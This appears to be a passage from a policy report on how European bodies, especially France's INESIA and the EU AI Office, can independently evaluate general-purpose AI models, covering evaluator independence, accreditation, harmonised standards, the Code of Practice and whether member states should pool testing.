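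INESIA could favour Mistral without falsifying any results. It could choose tests on which Mistral does well, give the American models more attempts at dangerous tasks, or publish the flattering half of the comparison first. It could also favour the American companies by accident. Because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, INESIA can remove their safeguards and test them as thoroughly as it likes, but it may have to test the American models with their filters on. If it put both sets of results in one table, Mistral's models would look more dangerous partly because Mistral had been more open.

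The body should publish two comparisons. One would test each product as customers get it, using the same requests and number of tries for each. The other would test what each model can do without safeguards, and the body would leave an American model's row blank if its developer refused access. INESIA should write down the tasks, scoring rules and publication date before it runs any tests. The DGE and AMIAD should have no role in the review.

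Graders should also work without knowing which company's model wrote each answer. Suppose one group knows the names and marks 12 of Mistral's 200 answers as harmful and 22 of an American model's 200. A second group grades the same answers without the names and marks 19 of Mistral's and 21 of the American model's. The gap shrinks from ten answers to two, so the names probably influenced the first group. An experienced grader may still recognise a model's style, so a foreign institute should regrade a sample.

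These precautions also protect Mistral, because a French body that expects accusations of favouritism may be harsher on the national company to prove them wrong. The body would best show its independence in a case where the government itself had something to lose, for example by publishing a review of the assistant before the rest of the civil service gets it.

### How the AI Office plans to score outside evaluators

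Private evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest, because developers choose them and often pay them. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules to correct it. The AI Office is developing a system that scores outside evaluators on how qualified and independent they are. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October.

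The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* sets out two groups of criteria for evaluators. To be qualified, they should have expertise in the danger they are testing and the skills to assess systemic risk. To be independent, they should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. An evaluator would lack managerial independence if one of the developer's directors sat on its board, financial independence if it earned most of its income from that developer, and operational independence if the developer chose its tests.

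The participants responded positively overall but raised concerns, asked how the scoring would work, and made suggestions about the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in its written report, which it describes as its current view and may revise as the field develops.

A scoring system could go wrong if a good score on one criterion made up for a bad score on another. For example, an evaluator that scores 9 out of 10 for qualification and 2 for independence would have a higher average (5.5) than one that scores 5 for both, even though its client could probably influence what it publishes. The Office could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion. It should also look at an evaluator's total income from AI companies, because a firm whose income comes equally from five developers may be reluctant to upset any of them.

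The proposal covers only evaluators whom developers engage under the Code of Practice. The European Commission's invitation to the workshop excluded members of the scientific panel and experts whom the Commission appoints itself, for whom it has separate criteria. INESIA's members would fall under the system only if a developer engaged them, and even then the system might not capture their main conflict of interest. If Mistral hired LNE, LNE could score well because Mistral had no influence over it, although the French state has an interest in both.

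### What accreditation would add

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for "qualified examiners". The established way to check that examiners are qualified is accreditation, which commercial laboratories already use. In France, Cofrac handles accreditation, and its assessors visit a laboratory, watch its staff work and check its records.

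Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory must show that its methods are valid for their intended use, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep records that would let somebody repeat the work, and manage threats to its impartiality. Only authorised staff may give opinions and interpretations in a report, and they must document the basis for them. For INESIA, the standard would turn many good habits, such as keeping transcripts and separating scores from conclusions, into requirements that an outsider regularly checks.

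ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which use professional judgement to decide whether something meets a set of requirements. Inspection is more like reading a developer's safety assessment than running a test. INESIA would first have to write down the requirements, for example that the developer tested the released version and set the threshold in advance. Two inspectors could then read the same assessment separately and compare their judgements.

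The inspection standard's independence rules could also be a problem for France. The 2012 edition reserves its strictest category, type A, for bodies that don't design, make, sell, buy, own or use the items they inspect and don't belong to a legal entity that does. ANSSI and PEReN are legally part of the French state, which buys and uses Mistral's models, so on a literal reading neither could qualify as type A when reviewing them. Inria and LNE are separate legal entities and would have a better case, but they would have to show that the state couldn't influence the outcome.

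Accreditation covers only specified methods, so LNE would need it specifically for tests of general-purpose models. Because AI tests change quickly, a laboratory would also need a flexible scope, which lets it update methods within agreed limits without a new assessment each time.

A laboratory could meet all these requirements and still use a test that reveals little about real danger. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less reliable as their subject goes from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents. INESIA should probably first seek accreditation for a simple test that it expects to repeat for years, such as one that measures how often a chatbot answers a fixed type of dangerous request. Accreditation for an experimental hacking range would cost more and could certify a method that was already out of date.

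### Statutory powers or a voluntary institute?

Supporters of statutory powers argue that a developer shouldn't decide whether anyone checks its work. ARI wants American law to set minimum safety standards for companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its own safety policy and whether that policy is good enough. Private firms could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge the policy. The examiners would also look at the company's procedures, because testing a model can't reveal that the developer skipped its own tests.

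ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The evaluator's report could serve as that evidence, so the report's quality would matter more than under a voluntary system.

The EU has the best evidence so far that legal powers reach companies that voluntary cooperation doesn't. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal information requests. More than 30 went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An institute that relied on voluntary cooperation could have done nothing more with those companies. However, these requests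 were about copyright and training data. A separate set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Commission hasn't named the recipients. It is too early to say whether either set changed what the companies do.

The case for a voluntary institute rests on what the British and American bodies achieved without such powers. According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, Britain's AISI tested Mythos before its general release, while the EU had chosen to impose legal duties on developers rather than set up its own testing team. The American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Three months later it reported that publicly known jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's new model, but both companies still gave it later models to test. Brookings adds that companies have voluntarily submitted facial recognition software to NIST for testing since 2017. They do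 so because buyers use the rankings.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose that developers voluntarily let the government test powerful models for two or three weeks before general release. They doubt that the president has the legal authority to make developers take part, but think developers would agree because none would want to have skipped the test if a wave of cyberattacks followed. If CAISI found a serious danger, the American cybersecurity agency could use its existing emergency fund to help hospitals, towns and companies prepare. Ball and Frazier warn that the agency would have to protect what developers tell it, because a leak could end the cooperation.

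This argument works best for a government that developers already want to please. Ball and Frazier themselves say that voluntary testing is probably the best way for developers to avoid mandatory testing, so the threat of a law is part of why developers cooperate. ARI goes further and says the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria in 2026. A small country can't make such threats, and the British institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 despite its excellent reputation.

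An authority with legal powers may still not know what to ask for. Martino Lena also points out that developers still partly define key terms in the rules that the AI Office enforces, including what counts as safe. Evaluators who talk to developers' engineers every week are more likely to learn which test is missing, but engineers may talk less freely to someone who can fine their employer.

For a body in the EU, it makes the most sense to keep evaluation separate from enforcement and leave the powers to compel and fine developers to the Commission. The French parliament can still decide how INESIA works. To prevent INESIA from being silenced, parliament could give it legal personality, a head with a fixed term, a duty to publish and protection from lawsuits over findings made in good faith. It could also let INESIA publicly name any developer that refuses a request, and require it to refer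 any case it can't resolve to the Commission.

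## How do a national body's findings reach European standards?

A national body can help its country's standards organisation write a European standard, or it can persuade the AI Office to include the body's findings in the Code of Practice. For general-purpose models, only the Code is an option at present, because the Commission hasn't asked anyone to write a standard on their risks.

### How a harmonised standard is made

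The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify how to measure either. Such details come from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

The Commission must consult the AI Board and other interested parties, including the Act's advisory forum, before it requests a standard, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. It sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021.

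JTC 21's working groups draft the standards. National standards bodies such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany run their own committees, where companies, laboratories and public bodies agree on a national position and choose experts to send to JTC 21. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* also lists European stakeholder organisations among the main participants. These represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

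A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. The draft passes if at least 55% of those voting approve it and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. France has roughly 11% of the members' combined population, so AFNOR needs allies to block a draft. Even France, Germany and Italy together have about a third, slightly less than they would need.

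The Commission then reviews the standard. It told the EU's Ombudsman that it would use experts from its AI Office and Joint Research Centre, and a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The Commission says the checklist covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible and objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

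If the standard passes, the Commission cites it. Article 40 of the AI Act then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still show that the company doesn't comply, but it has to produce the evidence. A company can also prove compliance without following the standard.

### One citation and many drafts

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this process. It covers how companies that sell high-risk systems organise their governance, their documentation and their control of a system over its lifetime, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The presumption applies to Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a system that fails the Act's accuracy requirement.

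The public enquiry on prEN 18286, the draft standard on quality management systems for the EU AI Act, began on 30 October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2026), and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 12 July as the date of adoption and 14 October as the date the standard takes legal effect.

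Other important CEN-CENELEC standards were still drafts in mid-2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were available as drafts by July.

| Subject | Document | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
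| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Systemic risks of general-purpose models | None | Not requested |

In September 2026, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The Commission hadn't yet cited any of the 18, so the count overstates progress. The 18 include technical reports, which only give information, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

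Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, and its second moved the deadline to August 2026. In autumn 2025, CEN-CENELEC's technical board adopted two decisions to support JTC 21, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A small group would finish six late drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, though EN 18286 still went through one. The aim was to publish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

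The delay helped to postpone the law's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, when companies would have had no cited standard to follow. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date so that standards and other support could be ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

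EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from enquiry to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in spring 2027, and companies will have about seven months to apply it before the first new date. Any serious disagreement in the enquiry could use up most of that time.

Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties apply without any harmonised standard, since the European Commission's 2025 request for standards concerns high-risk systems. The Commission chose to test the Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. None of the overdue draft standards would show a developer how to test a future model like Mythos for hacking skills.

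### Two judgments on the status of standards

Private organisations write and sell harmonised standards, but the EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law. It established this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin and blamed the supplier after the floors and walls were damaged. The contract relied on an Irish standard that implemented a European one, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard.

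The Court said it could interpret the standard, because the standard had legal effects once the Commission had published its reference. It stressed that the Commission requests standards, monitors the work and decides on publication. But it held that the legal presumption attached to the standard didn't bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality. A developer that followed an AI standard with a published reference might therefore still lose a contract case against a customer.

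In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards body, and the EU's General Court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that affects them, but it didn't abolish copyright in standards.

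The two judgments matter to a national body because a court may have to interpret a test requirement that the body helped to write. A requirement that states the number of tries leaves a developer and the AI Office less to argue about than one that calls for "adequate" elicitation.

The 2024 judgment covers finished standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, notes that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect before citation, so the ruling doesn't apply to them or to the committee's papers. That reading is defensible, but it means the public can read a rule without learning who asked for it. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance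 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Code, common specifications and ISO

Under Article 56, the AI Office helps developers, experts and other interested parties to draw up codes of practice. Developers may rely on the current Code to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard exists. The Code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for cited standards and common specifications. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must show compliance by other adequate means.

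Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. Article 41 allows them if a standard is late, fails to comply with the request or doesn't deal sufficiently with fundamental rights. Springlex (2024) reproduces a recital under which the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity before it takes this step. Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption as those that follow a standard. A committee of member-state representatives votes on common specifications, and the national standards bodies have no vote.

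In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21, might fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It probably couldn't yet write them for the risks of general-purpose models anyway, because Article 41 requires it to request a standard on the subject first.

European committees can also adopt an international standard from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations. This saves drafting time and lets a company follow one standard in several markets. The Commission considered doing this for quality management but ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because it found basic differences in what the standard and the Act mean by "risk" and in the purposes of their management systems.

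ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be the company's own, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment tool that unfairly rejected older applicants could be a small risk to its seller's objectives but a serious one under the Act. A national body that takes a test method to ISO should therefore check that the method measures harm to the public.

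### Where a national body can take part

INESIA can't join AFNOR's committee in its own name because it isn't a legal entity, but LNE and Inria can, and the state can send people from ANSSI. They would be a few members among many, but they can bring a worked-out test method, with a procedure, a formula for the result and a margin of error. LNE develops such methods routinely.

They can also help with reference datasets. A standard could describe how to build the dataset, and a laboratory such as LNE could keep the test questions secret and run the test, since printing the questions in the standard would soon make them useless.

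CEN-CENELEC's rules create two practical problems. Experts assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to the organisation, and may keep using their own material only if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the common work. A public body should therefore make sure before contributing that it can keep publishing its method. Working documents may also be shared only among participants, so an LNE expert couldn't simply forward a draft to a colleague at PEReN.

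A national body should get involved before the public enquiry. Under the emergency rules, if a draft does well enough in the enquiry to skip the formal vote, JTC 21 leaves the enquiry comments for the next edition. A body that waited for the enquiry could find a real fault in a test and still see the Commission cite the standard unchanged.

Findings can also reach JTC 21 through Commission officials. Seven are registered as observers on the committee, including five from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. They warn the committee when a draft is likely to fail the Commission's review, but they don't write or vote on standards. If INESIA shows them that a system passes a draft test but fails in use, they have a concrete reason to object. Member states can also raise such results in the AI Board's subgroup on standardisation.

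The advisory forum brings together companies, civil society and researchers. In November 2026 it elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). INESIA has no automatic seat on the forum. It could brief members before the forum advises the Commission on a request for model standards, when it could still influence what the standard must cover.

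If a bad standard gets through all this, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. Suppose the Commission cites a standard for testing chatbots against 100 fixed attacks. LNE rewords the attacks and finds that 30% of them succeed against ten chatbots that passed. LNE can't object itself, but the French government can, by sending the Commission the results with a detailed explanation. After consulting a committee of member states, the Commission decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Until it decides, companies that follow the standard keep the presumption of conformity.

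Article 11 also covers objections made before a standard is cited, when the Commission can refuse to cite it or cite only part of it. A body that doubts a test should therefore run its experiment while the standard is still a draft.

### From a finding to a requirement

Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 hacking exercises, allowing one million tokens for each. The model completes 18, and the developer concludes that it would be little use to a skilled attacker. INESIA reruns the test and gets 19 with the same budget, 31 with four million tokens and 44 with sixteen million. At $5 per million tokens, the largest budget costs $80 per exercise. The developer's score was accurate for the budget it used, but weak elicitation had understated the model's ability by more than half.

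INESIA wants a rule that would prevent this. "Developers shall test thoroughly" is too vague for anyone to check. "Developers shall employ experienced testers" would run into the Commission's checklist, because it concerns the company's competence. A testable version might look like this:

1. The developer runs each capability test behind a safety claim at three or more computing budgets, each at least double the one before.
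2. It tries at least two sets of tools, one of them publicly available, and uses the better one.
3. It reports the score at every budget with the number of exercises, the tries at each, the refusals and a 95% interval.
4. It may call the highest score the model's limit only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the last doubling added less than five percentage points. Otherwise it must state that the test did not find the limit.
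5. It keeps the transcripts and gives them to the AI Office on request.

The model in the example would fail the fourth clause. Its score rose by 13 points when INESIA last quadrupled the budget, or about six and a half points per doubling.

The fourth clause also affects how large the test must be. Suppose a developer doubles the budget and the score stays the same, because five exercises in 100 turn from failure to success and five go the other way. The true gain could still be above zero. A simple upper limit for it, with 95% confidence, is

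1.645 × √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the share of exercises whose result changed and *n* is the number of exercises. With *d* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, the limit is 5.2 points, so even a flat score wouldn't quite satisfy the clause. With 400 exercises it would be 2.6 points. Running 400 exercises at one, two, four, eight and sixteen million tokens would cost about $62,000, which a leading developer can easily afford.

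For INESIA to put this into a harmonised standard, the Commission would first have to request one for models. JTC 21 would then have to draft it and hold the enquiry and vote, and the Commission would have to review and cite it. For EN 18286, this took about 41 months from the original request. At the same speed, a request sent in January 2027 would lead to a citation in about June 2030. JTC 21 might be faster because it has learned from its first attempt, but testing models for dangerous abilities is harder to agree on than quality management.

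The Code offers a much quicker route. It already requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, so INESIA only has to persuade the AI Office that this should include testing at several budgets. The Office could say so in guidance modelled on the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the Code's provisions on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. That report analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A similar report on elicitation could be ready within months.

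The Office could also add the five clauses to the next version of the Code. The first version took a little over nine months to draft, so a revision that began in January 2027 might be ready that autumn.

| | Guidance on the Code | Revised Code | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely time | Several months | About 9 months | About 41 months |
| Who decides | AI Office | AI Office, after work with developers and experts | National standards bodies, then the Commission |
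| Whom it reaches | Signatories, as a reading of what they signed | Developers that sign the new version | Any developer that chooses to follow it |
| Effect for a developer that follows it | Helps to show that it keeps to the Code | Helps to show that it complies with the Act | Presumption of conformity |

Developers help revise the Code and can refuse to sign the revised version, so they may try to weaken the fourth clause. The Commission is also unlikely to make the Code compulsory soon. In February 2026 it gave secondary legislation on codes of practice low priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

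INESIA should still start with the Code. A presumption of conformity helps the public only if the test is good. If a standard fixed the largest token budget at sixteen million, a developer could still use that figure in 2032, when attackers might routinely use a hundred times as many tokens, and the AI Office would have to overcome the presumption to object. Using the test under the Code for a few rounds would reveal such mistakes while they are still fairly easy to correct.

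### Public bodies that have shaped a standard

The Commission's own experts have had a documented influence on the AI standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including staff of the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. Because the Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, companies that want a presumption of conformity for quality management now use EN 18286.

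Stakeholder organisations also helped write EN 18286. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote it. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, states that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, but doesn't identify a clause that ANEC changed.

There is little public evidence of whether LNE and ANSSI have influenced European standards. LNE describes its role in INESIA as evaluating models, securing them and supporting regulation, and doesn't mention standards. French institutes may still have had influence that outsiders can't see. JTC 21's papers are confidential, and its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under its code of conduct, participants should not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. An LNE engineer could therefore have written much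 of a standard without outsiders knowing. LNE and ANSSI could partly fix this by publishing a list of the standards they work on and the changes they proposed.

### Company influence, slow standards and immature science

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI standards. It had also asked the Commission about a JTC 21 plenary held in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The European Commission (2025) answered that the Irish standards body had organised the meeting and could choose the venue, and that a university had hosted the next one, in Bath. The venue probably matters less than which organisations can afford to send engineers to meetings for three years.

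The Commission points to a survey begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This figure may understate industry's influence, because an independent may be a consultant with a client in the industry. That is why the complainant wants consultants to disclose their clients. A head count also doesn't show who wrote the text.

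To make representation more balanced, the EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but this money covers standards of every kind, from toys to lifts. The Commission opposes applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards committees, because they would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That concern is reasonable, since a committee without anyone who builds these systems would write poor standards. But the rules could require members to disclose their interests without excluding anyone.

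The problem would be worse in a standard for general-purpose models, because few companies build the strongest models and their staff know the most about testing them. Public institutes would have to provide most of the informed opposition, so INESIA has good reason to send people to AFNOR before the Commission requests such a standard.

Standards also lag behind the models. A standard that prescribed AISI's Zero Energy range, which the strongest models solved at once, would have been out of date long before it was put to a vote. Separating the method from the tasks would help. The standard could require a developer to test at rising budgets until the score levels off. A public body could then keep the list of suitable exercises and replace those that had become too easy. Someone would still have to decide when an exercise was too easy, and developers would want a say in that decision.

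The hardest objection to answer is that evaluation science is too immature to fix in a standard. The institutes still disagree about how to test whole systems and how much detail to share. Under the Commission's checklist, tests should be reproducible and have objectively verifiable results, but for many dangers no such test exists. A committee that must produce a standard may then require only that a company have a procedure for testing biological risks, for example, without saying what a competent test would be.

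This is a strong argument against setting pass marks for dangerous abilities now, but a much weaker one against reporting rules. Evaluators don't need to agree on how many solved exercises make a model dangerous before they require developers to publish the budget, the number of tries and the margin of error. In the worked example, the first three clauses are ready to use now. The five-point limit in the fourth is a guess, and INESIA should test it on several older models before asking anyone to sign the clause.

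## Should each country review for itself, or should Europe pool the work?

Europe would probably do best to divide the work among a few national bodies. Each would specialise in one danger, and a second body would be ready to check its results. Europe doesn't have enough evaluators for 27 full institutes. A single central institute would cost less, but one dispute with a developer could leave the whole EU without access to a model. Each country should still keep a small team for tests that involve its own networks or language.

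### The French council's argument

The Conseil de l’IA et du numérique made its case in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos. The argument has four premises:

1. Britain, the United States and China know much more than France about the strongest models.
2. Developers have a commercial reason to call their models dangerous, so somebody else has to check.
3. Talented people gather around the laboratories at the frontier, so a country without access to that work will fall further behind.
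4. A European network of evaluators built around INESIA would narrow the gap.

France does have less information than Britain and the United States. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 40 organisations, almost all of them American. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that AISI published its tests within six days of the announcement, and that the British government wrote to business leaders about the risks two days later. France could only read the results. The council offers no evidence about China, whose institutes can easily test Chinese models but may know no more about Mythos than France does.

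The council is also right about the commercial motive. It recalls that in February 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then published it later that year. It credits AISI with calming the excitement over Mythos by showing that the model could exploit weakly defended systems. But France learned this from a free British report. The example shows that someone other than the developer should test a model, but the tester doesn't have to be a French institute.

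The point about talent is plausible, but it can also support pooling, since 27 institutes would compete for the same few people. The fourth premise is the weakest, because founding an institute doesn't give it access to a model, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. The council asked for a European network with INESIA at its centre, so its note better supports a French-led network than a self-sufficient French institute.

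### Independent checks, national security and languages

The EU's approach favours several independent verifications over reliance on companies' own assessments, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026). More institutes would provide more independent checks only if they test in different ways. Suppose three institutes each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose all three run the same test, with the same software and prompts, and that this test has a 20% chance of being unable to reveal the ability. Even if each institute's overall chance of missing it is still 30%, all three now miss it about 20% of the time, so the second and third institutes add little to the first.

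National security gives a country a better reason to have its own testers. A government may want to know whether a model could break into a copy of its tax office's network. It would have to show the testers how the network is built and where it is weak, which no government will want to share with 26 others. The tests require a cybersecurity agency with a secure laboratory and access to the model, but no experts on pathogens or AI research. This argument therefore supports a small national team rather than a full institute.

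The language argument also supports a small role for each country. A filter that works in English may fail in Hungarian, and a grader who doesn't read Hungarian can't tell whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a central team sends a model the same 400 requests in each of the 24 official EU languages. At three minutes an answer, grading takes 20 hours per language. Each country could supply a trained native speaker for a week, and the central team could do the rest.

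### The case for pooling

Experts are scarce even in Brussels, where a little over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of the 27 member states hired a team of 12, the EU would need 324 evaluators, about eight times the unit's staff.

Governments also struggle to pay technical experts enough. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top companies can earn seven figures. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser post closed in December 2024, and Farrell reported that the post was still empty in April 2026. AISI can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary by counting the cost as research and development, but it still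 loses people. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, told Axios that British officials he was working with had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

By November 2026, 16 of the EU's 27 member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing an authority to enforce the AI Act, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Ten of them had made only a preliminary decision, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia hadn't chosen an authority. Staffing an evaluation institute is much harder than appointing an authority, so these governments are unlikely to do it soon.

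Each additional institute gives secrets another place to leak from. If each of 27 institutes had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24% (1 − 0.99²⁷). A central institute would have to guard only one site, but that site would hold more secrets and attract better spies.

Hungary's experience shows how the fear of leaks weakens a country's bargaining position. In September 2026 its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the country was not starting from an easy position in its planned talks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, because foreigners believed that Russian intelligence had moved freely through its systems for 16 years (Qubit, *Lehet, hogy jobbat tenne az emberiségnek, ha lassítanánk a szuperintelligenciáért folyó versenyt*, 2026). Hungary also has only about 2% of the EU's population. No developer would lightly give up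 the whole EU market, which The Record puts at around 450 million customers, and only the Commission can threaten to withdraw a model from it.

That threat can also discourage developers from giving early access to their models. Leading developers have so far preferred to have AISI evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power, according to Euronews (2026). Technology companies also dispute whether the EU's rules apply before a model goes on sale. Until that dispute is settled, early access depends largely on developers' goodwill, and a testing body separate from the AI Office is more likely to get it. This is a reason to separate testing from enforcement, but not a reason to have 27 institutes, because a central institute could also be separate from the AI Office.

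### Would developers have to sit the same test 27 times?

Developers might reasonably object to repeating the same procedure for every government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* warns that diverging efforts could force them through "multiple, potentially inconsistent access and evaluation processes" and delay tools that defenders need, though the center is not itself a developer. OpenAI's founders have asked for common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Several testers could still apply those standards.

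The objection to separate national reviews is fair when a body needs the developer's help. Twenty-seven confidentiality agreements and 27 inspections of secure laboratories would waste everyone's time. The objection is much weaker when a body tests the public product through a paid account or regrades transcripts that another institute already holds, because neither takes much of the developer's time. Member states could resolve most of the problem by agreeing to accept the same application form and security check.

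### Capgemini, Wavestone and LNE

The AI Office has already begun to pool some of the work. It has hired a consortium made up of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's LNE to help with the cyber risks of advanced models. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists Capgemini's tasks as modelling new risks, developing evaluation tools, designing methods for checking compliance, and carrying out technical assessments on demand. The article gives neither the contract's value nor its duration. The Commission should make both easy to find, since they would show how much testing it has bought and how far the firms depend on the Commission.

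ITPro suggests the work could lead to compulsory technical audits before release. The contract alone can't make audits compulsory, but it could produce the tests that a later law might require.

LNE, a member of INESIA, already works for the central authority. France gains experience from this, but confidentiality may prevent LNE from telling Inria or ANSSI what it learns. France should find out what LNE may share before it counts the consortium's work as part of INESIA's capacity.

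The two consulting firms have other public customers:

- Capgemini's British company held a £4.5 million contract to support AISI from April 2024 to March 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2024).
- Capgemini also belongs to a group that protects 71 EU institutions and agencies under a four-year contract, as reported in Consultancy.eu's *EC selects Capgemini, Airbus Protect, PwC and Nviso to secure European institutions* (2025).
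- Wavestone (2026) is helping ENISA to build a platform on which companies will report security problems in their products.

This gives the firms a reason to keep the Commission happy, though it doesn't make them dependent on an AI developer. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias findings towards what management wants. Here the Commission is the paying client, so the firms' findings could be biased towards the conclusion it prefers. If one supplier helps both British and European testers, their results may also be less independent than they look.

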